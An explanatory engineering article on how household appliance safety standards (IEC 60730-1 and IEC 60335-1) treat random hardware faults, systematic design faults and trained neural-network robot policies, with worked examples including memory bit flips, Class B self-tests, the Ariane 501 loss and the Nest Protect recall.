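# Random Hardware Faults, Systematic Faults and Trained Policies in Appliance Control Software Standards

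## Appliance controllers, their software classes and the two kinds of fault

International safety standards for household appliances divide the faults of a software-based control into two kinds. A random hardware fault is a physical defect or disturbance in a component that occurs at an unpredictable time, such as a memory bit sticking at zero. A systematic fault is a defect introduced during specification, design, coding or manufacture, and it recurs under the same conditions until someone changes the design or the process. The product has to detect random hardware faults while it is running, and the manufacturer has to prevent systematic faults through its development process.

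This division developed around machines whose programs engineers write line by line. A home robot's movements may instead be controlled by a neural network, which can produce a dangerous movement even when every component works and every stored instruction runs correctly. It is not obvious which kind of fault that is, or whether it is a fault at all.

### What the controller does

A modern washing machine or oven contains a microcontroller, a single chip that combines a processor, memory, and input and output circuits. Many times a second, the chip reads the sensors (water temperature, door position, motor speed), runs a stored program on the readings and sets the voltage on its output pins. A pin supplies only a few volts and very little current, so it drives a transistor or relay that switches the heater, motor or door lock.

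Older appliances did much of this mechanically. A bimetal switch has two bonded strips of metal that expand at different rates, so it bends as it heats up. At a certain temperature it pulls a contact open and turns off the heater. Its contacts can weld together, and its switching temperature can drift with age. Test houses could check for these faults by operating the switch repeatedly and measuring the drift. *What Product Development Teams Need to Know* (2026), by the testing company Intertek, describes how microcontrollers, firmware (the program stored in the chip) and low-voltage signals that switch the load indirectly have replaced such parts. It argues that the old tests cannot deal adequately with the failures the new parts introduced.

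In a controller, the temperature signal passes through a sensor, a converter, a memory cell, a comparison in the program and an output pin before it affects the heater, and a defect at any of these points can leave the heater on. Endurance testing does little to reveal faults in the program, because a wrong line of code does not wear out and may take effect only on a combination of readings that no test includes.

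Functional safety is the discipline that deals with this. Intertek describes its aim as building a control that detects a hazardous condition, responds correctly and moves to a safe state when necessary. The hazard itself remains, because a washing machine, for example, still has to heat water.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect. The formal definition, reproduced by the OPC Foundation, an industrial standards body, is an "abnormal condition" that may reduce or remove a unit's capability to perform a required function. An error is the wrong internal state that a fault causes. A failure is the loss of the required function that may follow.

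Suppose a washing machine stores the water temperature as a whole number of degrees in eight bits of memory, and the bit worth 64 sticks at zero. This fault has no effect during a 60 °C wash, because that bit is zero in every number below 64. During a 90 °C wash, the stored value drops to 0 when the water reaches 64 °C. The wrong value is an error, but the machine still behaves correctly because the heater should be on at this point anyway. The failure occurs when the water reaches 90 °C. The program compares the stored value of 26 with 90 and leaves the heater on, so the water goes on to boil.

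Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, calls the step from fault to error "activation" and the step from error to failure "propagation". The chain can continue, because the failure of one part is a fault in the larger system. The washing machine may still be safe after its controller fails if it has a separate thermal cut-out.

*Typology of failure rates*, from the French engineering reference Techniques de l'Ingénieur, classifies failures by whether they can put a safety system into a dangerous state or stop it from doing its job. If the same bit had stuck at one, the controller would read 20 °C water as 84 °C and a 60 °C wash would stay cold, but nobody would get hurt.

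The definition of failure depends on what the required function is. Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Dependability and its Threats*, count a departure from correct service as a failure both when the system does not comply with its specification and when "the specification did not adequately describe its function". So a machine can fail while doing exactly what its specification prescribes. The consultancy Kenexis, in its *Functional Safety Podcast*, reads out a related note to a standard definition of failure. Under this note, engineers may specify some functions as behaviour to avoid, and it is a failure if that behaviour occurs.

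### Random hardware failures and systematic failures

The usual definitions of the two kinds of fault come from IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which committees for particular industries draw on for their own standards. Ladkin's *Systematic and random error in systems* (2018), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes both definitions from the standard's 2010 edition.

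A random hardware failure occurs "at a random time" and results from one or more degradation mechanisms in the hardware. Components degrade at different rates, and manufacturing tolerances make them fail after different times in service. A manufacturer with many units in the field can therefore predict how often they will fail, but not when a particular one will. As Ladkin explains, "random" here means that the equipment breaks and has no deeper statistical meaning.

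A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or something similar can eliminate it. Suppose a programmer types 99 where a washing machine's specification has 90. Every machine with that program overheats the water on every 90 °C wash. Fitting a new circuit board with the same program does not fix the problem, and anyone can reproduce the failure by running a 90 °C wash. IEC 61508 gives human error as an example of a cause, and the error can lie in the safety requirements, the hardware or the software.

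Engineers can estimate the rate of failures from hardware degradation with reasonable accuracy, but not the rate of systematic failures, because the events that lead to them are hard to predict. According to Kenexis, the calculations its trade uses to verify a system's safety integrity level (IEC 61508's grade for how dependable a safety function must be) basically cover random hardware faults. Engineers can therefore learn almost nothing about mistakes in the program from a good result.

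IEC 61508 classifies every failure of a safety-related system as either random hardware or systematic. Ladkin takes this to mean that "systematic" covers whatever is not a random hardware failure, which makes it a very wide category. Morgan (2018) objected to the wording on the mailing list, in *Systematic and random error in systems*, pointing out that a stray particle of light can flip a bit in memory at random without degrading anything, and asking how documentation could eliminate a failure. The first objection seems right to me as a point about wording, and it is the reason for counting passing disturbances, as well as lasting defects, as random hardware faults.

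### The appliance standards and their software classes

Appliances have their own standards. IEC 60730-1 covers automatic controls, such as thermostats and the electronic boards that have replaced them, and its Annex H contains the functional safety requirements. IEC 60335-1 covers the whole appliance, and its Annex R covers software evaluation. Each annex lists faults that the running control must handle and techniques that developers should use, so both annexes address both kinds of fault. IEC 60335-1 takes precedence over generic standards on the same subject, so IEC 61508 supplies useful definitions but does not override it.

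The current edition of IEC 60730-1 is the sixth, IEC's *Automatic electrical controls* (2022). The part of that series covering displacement controls, IEC's *Automatic electrical controls* (2026), still builds on it. The current edition of IEC 60335-1 is 6.1, IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2025), which combines the 2020 sixth edition with Amendment 1 of October 2025. IEC recommends that countries adopt the amended text 12 to 36 months after publication, so some may not adopt it until October 2028.

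Both annexes place software, or the control function it carries out, in one of three classes. Class A covers functions that nobody relies on for safety, such as the display of the remaining wash time. Class B covers functions that prevent fire, electric shock or injury, and Class C covers those that prevent special hazards such as an explosion. According to Intertek, a Class B control must tolerate a single fault, and a Class C control must also tolerate a second. Class C therefore usually requires two channels (complete paths from input through processing to output) or one reliable channel with independent monitoring. Most household appliances need only Class B, according to the chip maker Microchip. Microchip's *Software Classes* also includes an older wording, in which Class B software prevents hazards if a fault "other than a software Fault" occurs in the appliance. That wording covers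 faults elsewhere in the appliance, such as a heater relay that welds shut, but not faults in the Class B software itself. In the same source, Class C software prevents hazards without the help of other protective devices.

An interpretation sheet for IEC 60335-1, IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2007), turns this into a test. Software must be Class B if its failure would cause a hazard only in the presence of another fault, and Class C if its failure alone would cause a hazard. This test depends on whether another fault is needed to cause harm, whereas the wording about special hazards depends on the type of harm, so the two can put the same product's software in different classes.

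The clause numbers in IEC 60730-1 depend on the edition. The older class definitions were in H.2.21.1 to H.2.21.3, while the 2022 edition lists classes of control functions under 3.21. The title of Annex H also changed, from "Requirements for electronic controls" in the previous edition, which IEC (2020) last amended, to "Requirements related to functional safety". The same annex letter can cover different subjects in IEC 60335-1 and IEC 60730-1. Annex H of IEC 60335-1 is about switches, and Annex R of the 2022 IEC 60730-1 lists national differences for the United States.

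### Trained policies and the mug of hot water

A programmer writing control software for a washing machine includes a rule such as "if the door is open, keep the motor off". An inspector can find the line of code, trace it back to a requirement and test it by opening the door.

A trained policy, by contrast, is a function, usually a neural network, that maps sensor readings to robot commands. Training sets its parameters, called weights. The policy can be written as a = f(o; w), where o is the observation (such as a camera image and the joint angles), a is the command for the next fraction of a second, and w is the set of weights, which may number in the millions or billions. The network multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the results, passes each sum through a simple fixed curve, and repeats this through many layers to produce the command.

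One common way to find the weights is imitation. People steer the robot through a task many times while a computer records each observation oᵢ and the person's command aᵢ. A training program then adjusts w in many small steps to reduce the total squared difference between f(oᵢ; w) and aᵢ over all the recordings. Another way is reinforcement learning, in which the robot or a simulation of it tries different actions and the program adjusts the weights to raise a numerical score. In both cases, the manufacturer copies the finished weights into the robot's memory.

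The code that runs the network is ordinary software, and most of it only multiplies and adds. With different weights, the same code would do a different task, such as folding towels. The robot's behavior in a given scene depends on the weights, and no single weight stands for "child" or "hot". In a scene unlike any in the training data, the network still produces a command, which nobody chose or wrote down.

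IEC has begun to take account of such software. The draft new edition of IEC 61508's first part, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), includes a clarification on artificial intelligence in its scope. Voting on the draft closed on 13 November 2026, and the 2010 edition is still the published one.

Suppose someone asks a home robot arm at one end of a kitchen table to bring over a mug of just-boiled water, and a child is sitting between them. The camera and joint sensors give correct readings, and the child is in plain view. The memory holds exactly the weights that the manufacturer released. The processor correctly computes the command from those weights, and the motors carry it out. The arm moves slowly and grips the mug firmly. But the policy outputs a path that takes the mug directly over the child. If the child reaches up or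 someone bumps the arm, the water spills on the child.

Even the software class of this arm depends on which wording one uses. A scald is an injury to a person, which points to Class B, but the 2007 test points to Class C if only the policy keeps the mug away from the child. Whether IEC 60335-1 applies at all may depend on the country, because IEC leaves countries free to extend it, as far as is reasonable, to "appliances designed on new principles". IEC suggests that they then consider the likely users and risks such as hot surfaces and hazardous moving parts. IEC 60730-1 is less help in finding the danger because, as Intertek notes, it does not explicitly require a hazard or risk assessment. A product standards committee or the manufacturer has to write down that hot water must not pass over people.

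## Random hardware faults and the tests that detect them

In the mug example, every component of the robot works. Much of Annex H of IEC 60730-1 and Annex R of IEC 60335-1 deals with the opposite case, in which the program is correct but a component is faulty. Each annex has a table (Table H.1 and Table R.1) that lists, for each part of the controller, a fault the manufacturer must assume will occur and acceptable measures for detecting it.

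### What goes wrong in the chip

Most of a microcontroller's working memory (RAM) consists of six-transistor cells, each holding one bit as a voltage. Patel's *Accelerated Neutron SER Testing and Calculation of Terrestrial Failure Rates* describes how a particle can change that bit. The particle frees electric charge in the silicon, and the charge collects at a junction in one transistor and disturbs the cell's voltage. Another transistor supplies a limited current that pulls the voltage back. If the disturbance passes a threshold first, the bit flips.

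Some of these particles come from the chip's own package. Rauch's *Terrestrial Radiation Induced Soft Errors in Integrated Circuits* recounts a 1978 paper that traced flipped bits to alpha particles from uranium and thorium in the package's ceramic lid. Manufacturers have since purified their materials, and most of the remaining flips come from neutrons that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere. Shielding a chip from these neutrons would take metres of concrete or rock, according to *Soft Errors in Electronic Memory* (2004), a white paper by the chip maker Tezzaron.

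Engineers call this kind of flip a soft error because the cell is undamaged and works normally once the program writes new data to it. Electrical interference can also cause soft errors, for instance when a nearby motor or relay switches and puts a voltage spike on a signal line. Texas Instruments' *Soft error rate FAQs* lists noise and interference among the causes, but says that particles are the main cause in well-designed circuits.

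Other faults are permanent. Insulation a few atoms thick breaks down, or current gradually thins a metal track until it breaks. A line that shorts to the supply voltage reads as one from then on, and a line that shorts to ground reads as zero. Engineers call both "stuck-at" faults. The trade magazine Electronic Design gives the example of a washing machine in which the pin for a button shorts to the supply, which could start the motor unexpectedly and injure someone. The rate of permanent faults usually follows a bathtub curve. It is high at first, while weak parts fail, then stays low for years and rises again as parts wear out.

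The clock, an oscillator that sets the processor's pace, can also go wrong. One built from a resistor and a capacitor drifts with temperature and age, and a quartz crystal can start to vibrate at a multiple or fraction of its proper frequency. If a program measures ten minutes of heating by counting clock ticks and the clock runs at half speed, the heater stays on for twenty minutes.

### How often bits flip

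Engineers express these rates in FIT ("failures in time"), where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. For soft errors they quote FIT per megabit of memory, usually for New York at sea level, because the number of neutrons depends on altitude and location. Analog Devices' *Soft errors hard facts* says that IEC 61508 recommends assuming 1,000 FIT per megabit when no better figure is available, and that a widely used Siemens standard uses 1,200. *Random Hardware Faults* (2014), a post on an embedded-software blog, also arrives at 1,000 after comparing several sources.

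Take an appliance with 32 kilobytes of RAM, which is a quarter of a megabit:

1,000 FIT per megabit × 0.25 megabit = 250 FIT = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ flips per hour

If the appliance runs for 500 hours a year, its chance of a flip that year is about 1 in 8,000. A manufacturer with a million of these appliances in homes should expect about 125 flips a year. AMD's *Reliability Estimation* warns against confusing the two figures, because the total grows with the number of units sold but the risk to any one household stays the same.

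The starting figure is uncertain. *Trikarenos* (2024) reports 18,786 flips in about 2.6 million bits of memory on an experimental 28-nanometre microcontroller in a neutron beam. The exposure equalled roughly four million years of natural neutrons in New York. That is about 200 FIT per megabit for neutrons alone, or 25 flips a year in the million appliances. Tezzaron, reviewing reports from around 2000, found rates from below 100 to above 10,000 FIT per megabit and thought 1,000 to 5,000 reasonable. At 5,000, the million appliances would have 625 flips a year.

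Texas Instruments says that soft errors are many times more common than all permanent failures combined. Its goal for its chip technologies is fewer than 50 FIT over 100,000 hours at 105 °C. A million controllers that only just met this goal would have about 25 permanent failures a year.

Most flips do no harm. The program may overwrite the bit before reading it, or the bit may belong to something unimportant, such as a digit on the display. Ebrahimi, Evans and colleagues studied this on an emulated processor in *Comprehensive Analysis of Alpha and Neutron Particle-induced Soft Errors*. In each run they flipped one bit or a small group of bits at a random moment, let the program finish, and compared the final state with that of an undisturbed run. They sorted the errors into those that had disappeared, those that remained in the processor without affecting the result, and those that made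 the result wrong. So the 125 flips are 125 faults, but only some lead to failures. Still, *SEU Memory Faults*, by the functional safety consultancy exida, reports that soft errors are repeatedly the largest source of dangerous undetected faults in systems without protection against them.

### The Class B fault table

The table below gives the Class B rows as reproduced in a test report by VDE (2025), a German testing institute, with one or two of the accepted measures for each. The last column gives each measure's reference, meaning what the measure compares the controller's behaviour with. This column is not in the standards.

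| Part | Fault assumed | Accepted measure | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers | Bit stuck at 0 or 1 | Periodic self-test | The pattern just written |
| Program counter | Bit stuck at 0 or 1 | Monitoring of the program's timing or sequence | A separate timer, or the intended sequence |
| Interrupts | None, or too many | Time-slot monitoring | The number expected in a given interval |
| Clock | Wrong frequency | Frequency monitoring | A second time base |
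| Fixed memory | Any single wrong bit | Periodic checksum | A checksum stored in advance |
| Variable memory | Bits stuck or shorted together | Periodic memory test, or a parity bit | The pattern just written, or the stored parity bit |
| Memory addressing | Address line stuck | Parity that includes the address | The stored parity bit |
| Internal data path | Line stuck, or wrong address | Parity, including the address where needed | The parity bit sent with the data |
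| External communication | One or two wrong bits; wrong time or order | Cyclic redundancy check; time-slot monitoring | The check value in the message; the expected schedule |
| Digital and analog input/output | Open and short circuits; wrong input selected | Plausibility check | A known signal, or what is possible in the appliance |
| Custom chips | Any output outside the functional specification | Periodic self-test | The functional specification |

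Registers are the few storage locations inside the processor. To test one, the program writes a known pattern to it, reads the register back and checks that the value matches. A bit stuck at zero passes this test whenever the pattern has a zero in that position, so the program repeats the test with the inverse pattern.

The test of variable memory (RAM) follows the same principle but also has to find cells that affect their neighbours. Electronic Design recommends the March C algorithm, which fills a block of memory with zeros, then goes through it cell by cell, checking that each holds a zero before writing a one. Further passes swap the ones and zeros and reverse the direction. If writing to one cell changes another that the test has not yet reached, the test finds the wrong value when it gets there. The test overwrites the block, so the program first copies the data elsewhere and restores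 it afterwards.

This method does not work for fixed memory, which holds the program and its constants, because the contents must not change. Instead, the manufacturer calculates a checksum, a short number derived from all the stored bytes, and stores it in the chip. The running controller repeats the calculation and compares the results. In the simplest version, the checksum is the sum of the bytes. One flipped bit changes that sum by a power of two, so the test always detects it, but two flips can cancel out. A match means only that the memory still holds what the manufacturer stored. If the programmer typed 99 instead of 90 for the maximum water temperature, the checksum includes the 99 and matches on every machine.

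The tests for several parts use time as the reference. A program cannot use its own clock to detect that the clock is slow, because all its time measurements are off by the same factor. It needs a second oscillator, or another regular signal such as the mains frequency, so that it can count the ticks of one during a fixed number of ticks of the other. For quartz clocks, the Class B row covers only multiples and fractions of the proper frequency, so it does not require a test for gradual drift in a crystal.

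The program counter holds the address of the next instruction. If one of its bits sticks, the processor jumps to the wrong part of the program, and the instructions that check for the fault may never run. A common safeguard is a watchdog, a separate timer that restarts the chip unless the program resets the timer on schedule. The interval between resets needs a minimum as well as a maximum, because a processor stuck in a short loop might reset the timer too often.

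Interrupts are signals that make the processor stop its current work and run a short routine, for example when a motor completes a turn. The program counts interrupts over a set period. According to Electronic Design, no general minimum or maximum exists, because the right number depends on the design. The appliance's designers therefore have to set the limits.

A parity bit can protect data moving between parts of the chip. It is an extra bit chosen to make the total number of ones even, so if one bit changes, the total becomes odd. If the calculation also covers the address, the check can catch data from the wrong location. For messages to other devices, the standard is stricter and requires any two valid messages to differ in at least three bits (a Hamming distance of 3), so that one or two wrong bits can never turn one valid message into another. A cyclic redundancy check, which attaches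 the remainder of a long division to the message, can provide this. The receiver repeats the division and compares remainders.

Inputs and outputs connect the chip to the rest of the appliance, and a stored number often doesn't help to test them. The chip can test its analog-to-digital converter by measuring a known voltage, and it can test an output pin by setting it and then reading its actual level. A temperature sensor, however, needs a plausibility check, which compares its readings with limits based on knowledge of the appliance. Water in a washing machine does not go from 20 °C to 90 °C in a second, so a jump like that points to a broken wire or a short circuit.

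Unlike the other rows, the row for custom chips, which a manufacturer has made or configured for a particular purpose, names no physical defect. The assumed fault is any output outside the "static and dynamic functional specification", which covers both the output's value and its timing. This covers far more than a stuck bit, because nobody has to say in advance how the chip might break. It also makes the test depend completely on the specification, so a dangerous output that the specification allows is not a fault under this row.

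### What the Class B tests can miss

The RAM fault assumed in Class B is a "DC fault", meaning that bits are stuck or shorted together. Soft errors are more common, but a test for stuck bits can miss them.

Suppose a washing machine stores the chosen temperature, 60 °C, as a number in RAM. A neutron flips the bit worth 64, and the number becomes 124. Water cannot reach 124 °C in an open drum, so the program never turns the heater off. The periodic memory test then copies the 124 to another part of memory and writes its patterns to the cell. Because the cell is sound, the test reads the patterns back correctly, restores the 124 and passes.

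If the flip had been in the measured temperature instead, the next sensor reading would have overwritten it a fraction of a second later. Values that the program writes once and relies on for hours are therefore the most exposed.

A parity bit catches the flip as soon as the program reads the number. The program can also keep a second copy with every bit inverted and compare the two before each use. An error-correcting code stores several check bits with each word, enough to locate and correct a single wrong bit. In a beam test, Texas Instruments' *SRAM SET Summary* (2025) found that memory with such codes was about a hundred times less susceptible to these upsets. One particle can also flip several neighbouring cells, and *A 55-nm SRAM Chip Scanning Errors Every 125 ns* (2025) notes that this can defeat the correction.

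The Class B table accepts parity for RAM, but it also accepts the periodic memory test on its own. Two manufacturers can therefore satisfy the same row even though only the one using parity has protection against the most frequent kind of upset in RAM.

A bit that sticks just after a periodic test can do harm until the next one, so the interval between tests has to suit the hazard. A 2-kilowatt heater takes about 20 seconds to warm ten litres of water by one degree, so a memory test every few seconds is easily frequent enough. The same interval may be too long for a motor that starts while someone has a hand in the drum. IEC 60730-1 requires the manufacturer to declare the detection time, and whether that time is acceptable is judged in the fault analysis.

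### What Class C adds

Texas Instruments' *Overview of IEC 60730 and UL 1998 Classifications* (2023) compares the faults for Class B and Class C. Class C covers wrong decoding and execution of instructions, such as when the processor carries out an "add" as a "subtract". Class B does not require a test for this or for faults in the processor's internal addressing and data paths. A Class B controller can therefore pass every required test of its registers and memory even if its processor calculates wrongly.

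Class C also requires a control to detect more kinds of fault elsewhere. In fixed memory, these include double-bit as well as single-bit errors. In RAM, they include "dynamic cross links", where activity in one cell disturbs another. Messages need protection against three wrong bits instead of two. Class C also covers faults in the devices that monitor a single channel or compare two channels, because a broken comparator could indicate agreement whatever its inputs were.

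*Functional Safety Solutions Class C*, from another chip maker, Renesas, states the requirement for fixed memory differently, as detection of 99.6% of all information errors. An eight-bit checksum detects about that share of arbitrary corruption. It has 256 possible values, so the checksum of a thoroughly scrambled memory will match the stored checksum by chance about once in 256 times, or 0.4%.

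### What VDE tested for NXP

Appliance manufacturers rarely write all these tests themselves. Chip makers supply libraries of self-test routines and have a testing institute examine them. On 1 August 2025, for example, the testing institute VDE issued a report for the chip maker NXP on its routines for microcontrollers with Arm Cortex-M4 and M7 processor cores.

The overall verdict was a pass, but the report covers only a few rows of the Class B table. The routines for registers, the program counter, fixed memory and RAM passed, and VDE counted memory addressing as covered by the two memory tests. VDE marked interrupts, the clock, the internal data path, external communication, input/output and custom chips "N/A", meaning the requirement did not apply to the product under test. These rows still apply to a finished washing machine if its safety depends on those parts. For RAM, the periodic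 memory test passed, and VDE marked parity "N/A". A manufacturer that uses the library therefore still has to protect stored values such as the chosen temperature against soft errors, either in the program or with a chip that has error correction.

VDE also examined how NXP had specified, written and tested the routines. The report records verdicts on individual requirements but does not include the share of faults that the routines detect. It includes a checksum of the library file so an appliance manufacturer can confirm it has downloaded the version that VDE examined.

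The appliance manufacturer was explicitly responsible for meeting two requirements. The control has to detect a fault before the appliance stops complying with clause 19 of IEC 60335-1, which covers abnormal operation, and the software also has to start up and shut down before then. VDE noted that whoever uses the routines has to ensure this. NXP cannot know how often its memory test will run, or whether a failed test will turn off a heater or only light a lamp.

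VDE applied the 2010 edition of IEC 60335-1 and the 2013 edition of IEC 60730-1 with its amendments, although IEC had published the sixth edition of IEC 60730-1 in 2022. A manufacturer seeking approval under the newer editions has to check what changed.

Microchip's *Class B Requirements* explains that no chip maker's library can cover the whole table because some tests depend on the application. Its example is the plausibility check on inputs and outputs. The same microcontroller might control an oven, where a reading of 200 °C is normal, or a washing machine, where it is impossible.

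## Systematic faults and the rules for avoiding them

The self-tests in the Class B fault table cannot detect a mistake such as the programmer writing 99 instead of 90, because the running machine has no correct number to compare it with. The appliance standards therefore address such mistakes earlier, by regulating how manufacturers specify, write, test and change their software.

### How design errors behave in use

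Every washing machine with the wrong number is as faulty on its first day as in its tenth year. Only the frequency of the trigger varies. If a household runs 200 washes a year and one in fifty is at 90 °C, its machine overheats the water four times a year. A neighbour who has the same machine but never washes above 60 °C never notices the fault.

If a program fails on a particular input, it always fails on that input. For this reason, IEC 61508 counts all software failures as systematic, as *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a book chapter on software reliability, explains. The chapter argues that engineers can still use statistics to analyse software, because the inputs may arrive at random, in which case the failures do too. They can then give a program a failure rate, but the rate describes the program together with the way people use it.

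Measuring such a rate takes a long time. For a SIL 2 function in continuous use, IEC 61508 requires a rate below one dangerous failure per million hours. If failures occur at a constant average rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). At a rate of one per million hours, this chance falls to 5% after about three million hours. To be 95% confident of meeting the limit, a manufacturer would therefore have to run 1,000 machines day and night for about four months without a dangerous failure. The test washes would also have to resemble home washes. The result would apply only to the version tested, because the chapter treats changed software as a new item.

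A spare unit that runs the same program does not protect against systematic faults either, because both units make the same mistake when they receive the same input. It does protect against random hardware faults, because two sound units are unlikely to break at the same moment.

### The loss of Ariane 501

The first Ariane 5, a European space rocket, was lost in this way on 4 June 1996. It veered off course about 37 seconds after its main engine began to ignite, then broke up and exploded. The official inquiry board reconstructed what happened in its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996).

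The rocket had two inertial reference systems, which measure orientation and movement, with identical hardware and software. One was active and the other ran alongside it as a backup, so the main computer could switch over if the active one failed. The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4 and included a routine for aligning the unit before lift-off. On Ariane 4, this routine kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the launch team could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. They had used this feature once, in 1989. The feature had no purpose on Ariane 5, but the developers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

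The routine calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4, the value never came near the limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the value became too large to convert. The backup unit detected the error and shut down, and about 0.05 seconds later the active unit did the same. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions to correct a deviation that had not occurred. Aerodynamic forces pulled the boosters away from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system.

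The specification required a unit to shut down after any software exception, meaning an error that the processor detects while running a program. This rule makes sense if a component has broken, because the backup probably still works. Lions traces the rule to a culture in the Ariane programme of "only addressing random hardware failures". In this case neither unit had broken, and nobody needed the result of the calculation after lift-off, so the error would have been harmless if the units had kept running.

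Engineers had several chances to find the problem. They had identified seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the processor's workload below 80%, believing that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The project partners also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. Simulations of complete flights used software models instead of the real units. After the accident, engineers ran the real software with the trajectory data from the flight, and it failed in the same way.

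The inquiry board blamed specification and design errors in the software. In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, Le Lann (1996) disagreed, arguing that the real causes lay in how the requirements were captured and how the whole system was designed. The fault is systematic on either account. I think Le Lann has a point, because the supplier had followed the specification it received. Checking the software against that specification would not have revealed that the rocket would fly a different path.

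### How IEC 60730-1 divides the work

Two adjacent requirements in Annex H of IEC 60730-1 set different measures for systematic and random faults. In VDE's report for NXP, they read "Systematic errors are avoided" and "Random faults are dealt with by a proper system configuration". The configuration includes the number of channels, the self-tests and any independent means of switching off. It must either be fail-safe or have safeguards that are completely independent of the safety-critical parts and can shut the appliance down.

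The same clause calls for special attention to systematic errors in custom chips, where a design mistake would be present in every chip.

For Class C, Annex H accepts two identical channels whose outputs the control compares. This comparison detects a broken component in one channel because the outputs differ, but it doesn't detect a programming mistake that both channels share, because their outputs still agree. The manufacturer has to find such mistakes during development.

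### The chain from requirements to change control

Annex H divides development into stages. A manufacturer may use a different method if it is disciplined and structured and includes design and test phases. The table below follows VDE's report, which uses the requirements of the 2013 edition with its amendments. "Static analysis" means examining a document or program without running it.

| Stage | What it covers | Reference for the check |
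|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Each safety function, its response time and class, and the handling of faults | No earlier document in the chain |
| Architecture | Division into modules, data flow, interrupts and timing | The safety requirements, by static analysis |
| Module design | The functions, data and interfaces of each module | The architecture, by static analysis |
| Code | Structured code that follows a coding standard | The module specification, by static analysis |
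| Module tests | Each module separately | The module design |
| Integration tests | The modules working together | The architecture |
| Validation | Normal inputs, anticipated events and conditions in which the control must act | The safety requirements |
| Change control | The proposed change, the reasons for it and its effect on safety | The reviews and tests specified for that change |

This chain gives the manufacturer several chances to find the programmer's 99. A reviewer comparing the code with the module specification should notice it. If the reviewer misses it, a module test with a simulated temperature of 91 °C will show that the heater is still on, and validation can reveal the same error in the complete program.

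If the 99 is instead in the safety requirements, the architecture, the module specification and the code all match it. The testers expect the heater to turn off at 99 °C, so the test passes when it does. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the requirements with an outside source, such as a limit in the appliance's own standard or an analysis of what could scald a user. IEC 60730-1 does not explicitly require such a risk assessment, so the quality of the requirements document depends heavily on the product standard and the people who write it.

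The rules also cover coding practices and development tools. A coding standard has to ban unsafe language features and prescribe good practice, which could include protecting every conversion to a smaller number format. The manufacturer must use development tools that have proved suitable in many applications, because a defective compiler (the program that translates source code into the processor's instructions) can introduce an error into correct code.

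Change control is necessary because a small edit can undo earlier work. The person proposing a change must state which hazards it may affect. The manufacturer then analyses its impact on safety, specifies the change and its tests, carries it out as planned, assesses the result and records everything. Each version of the software needs a unique identifier. According to Intertek, these controls continue after certification, with follow-up evaluations and checks on firmware versions in production.

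Some of these techniques came from IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general functional safety standard IEC 61508. IEC's *Automatic electrical controls for household and similar use* (2010), the fourth edition of IEC 60730-1, added them to clause H.11.12. IEC withdrew that edition in 2013, but the edition that VDE applied still has its software rules in the same clause.

### Whether the classes mainly target hardware

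Classes B and C can seem to be mainly about hardware, because the fault table lists parts of a chip and Microchip's older definition of Class B leaves out faults in the software itself.

Judged by the number of requirements, "mainly hardware" is a fair description of Annex R in the edition VDE used, but not of Annex H. In VDE's report, Annex H has 12 numbered clauses on controlling faults and 27 on avoiding them, while Annex R has 9 and 8. However, one control clause in each annex incorporates the whole fault table, in which VDE lists 15 separate items for Class B. Counting these items in place of that clause gives 26 control requirements and 27 avoidance requirements in Annex H, and 23 and 8 in Annex R.

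These counts are only a rough guide. Some control clauses, such as the one requiring unique labels for memory locations, have little to do with broken hardware. A short avoidance clause, such as the one requiring structured code, can affect months of work.

Some control measures also detect design errors. In program-sequence monitoring, the program records a marker at each checkpoint, and a monitor compares the markers with the intended order. The fault table includes this measure to detect a stuck program counter, but it can also detect a coding mistake that makes the program skip the door check before starting the motor. Time-slot monitoring can detect an endless loop, whether a broken component or a programmer caused it.

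NXP's library has another such measure, a check for stack overflow, which the table does not require. The stack is an area of memory where a program keeps temporary data. If a programmer reserves too little space for it, it can overflow and overwrite other data. The library places a known pattern at each end of the stack and checks whether the pattern has changed.

These measures detect a design error only if it disturbs the program's order, timing or use of memory. They don't detect the wrong temperature limit, because the program containing it still runs in the right order, on time and within its memory.

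### Evidence from incidents and recalls

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, examined 34 incidents involving control systems in a booklet, *Out of control* (2003). FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, an article for facility managers, gives the primary causes by phase:

| Phase | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 44% |
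| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

Specification and design together account for about three-fifths of the incidents, so most of the systems had their main defect before anyone used them. Specification is the largest group, and at that stage there is no earlier document to check against. The next largest group involves changes.

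The sample is so small that a single incident makes up about 3% of it. HSE published the booklet to raise awareness of preventable defects, so the incidents may not be typical. Household appliances are also outside HSE's usual field. The phases don't correspond exactly to the two kinds of fault, because a failure during operation might have either kind of cause. The analysis dates from 1995, but HSE still considers its findings valid. It is good evidence that poor specifications cause serious incidents, but weak evidence of how often they do so in appliances.

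One example from the home is the Nest Protect smoke and carbon monoxide alarm. In May 2014, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced a recall of all of the alarms, about 440,000 units (*Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms*, 2014). Users could silence some alerts by waving an arm near the alarm, but during a fire, other activity nearby could delay the alarm. Consumer Reports (2014) called this a "software glitch". Nest Labs had received no reports of injuries or damage.

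Every alarm left the factory with the feature switched on, so replacing one alarm with another of the same design would not have helped. The repair was a software update that disabled the feature. CPSC's notice mentions no broken component, and a memory test or checksum would have found no error.

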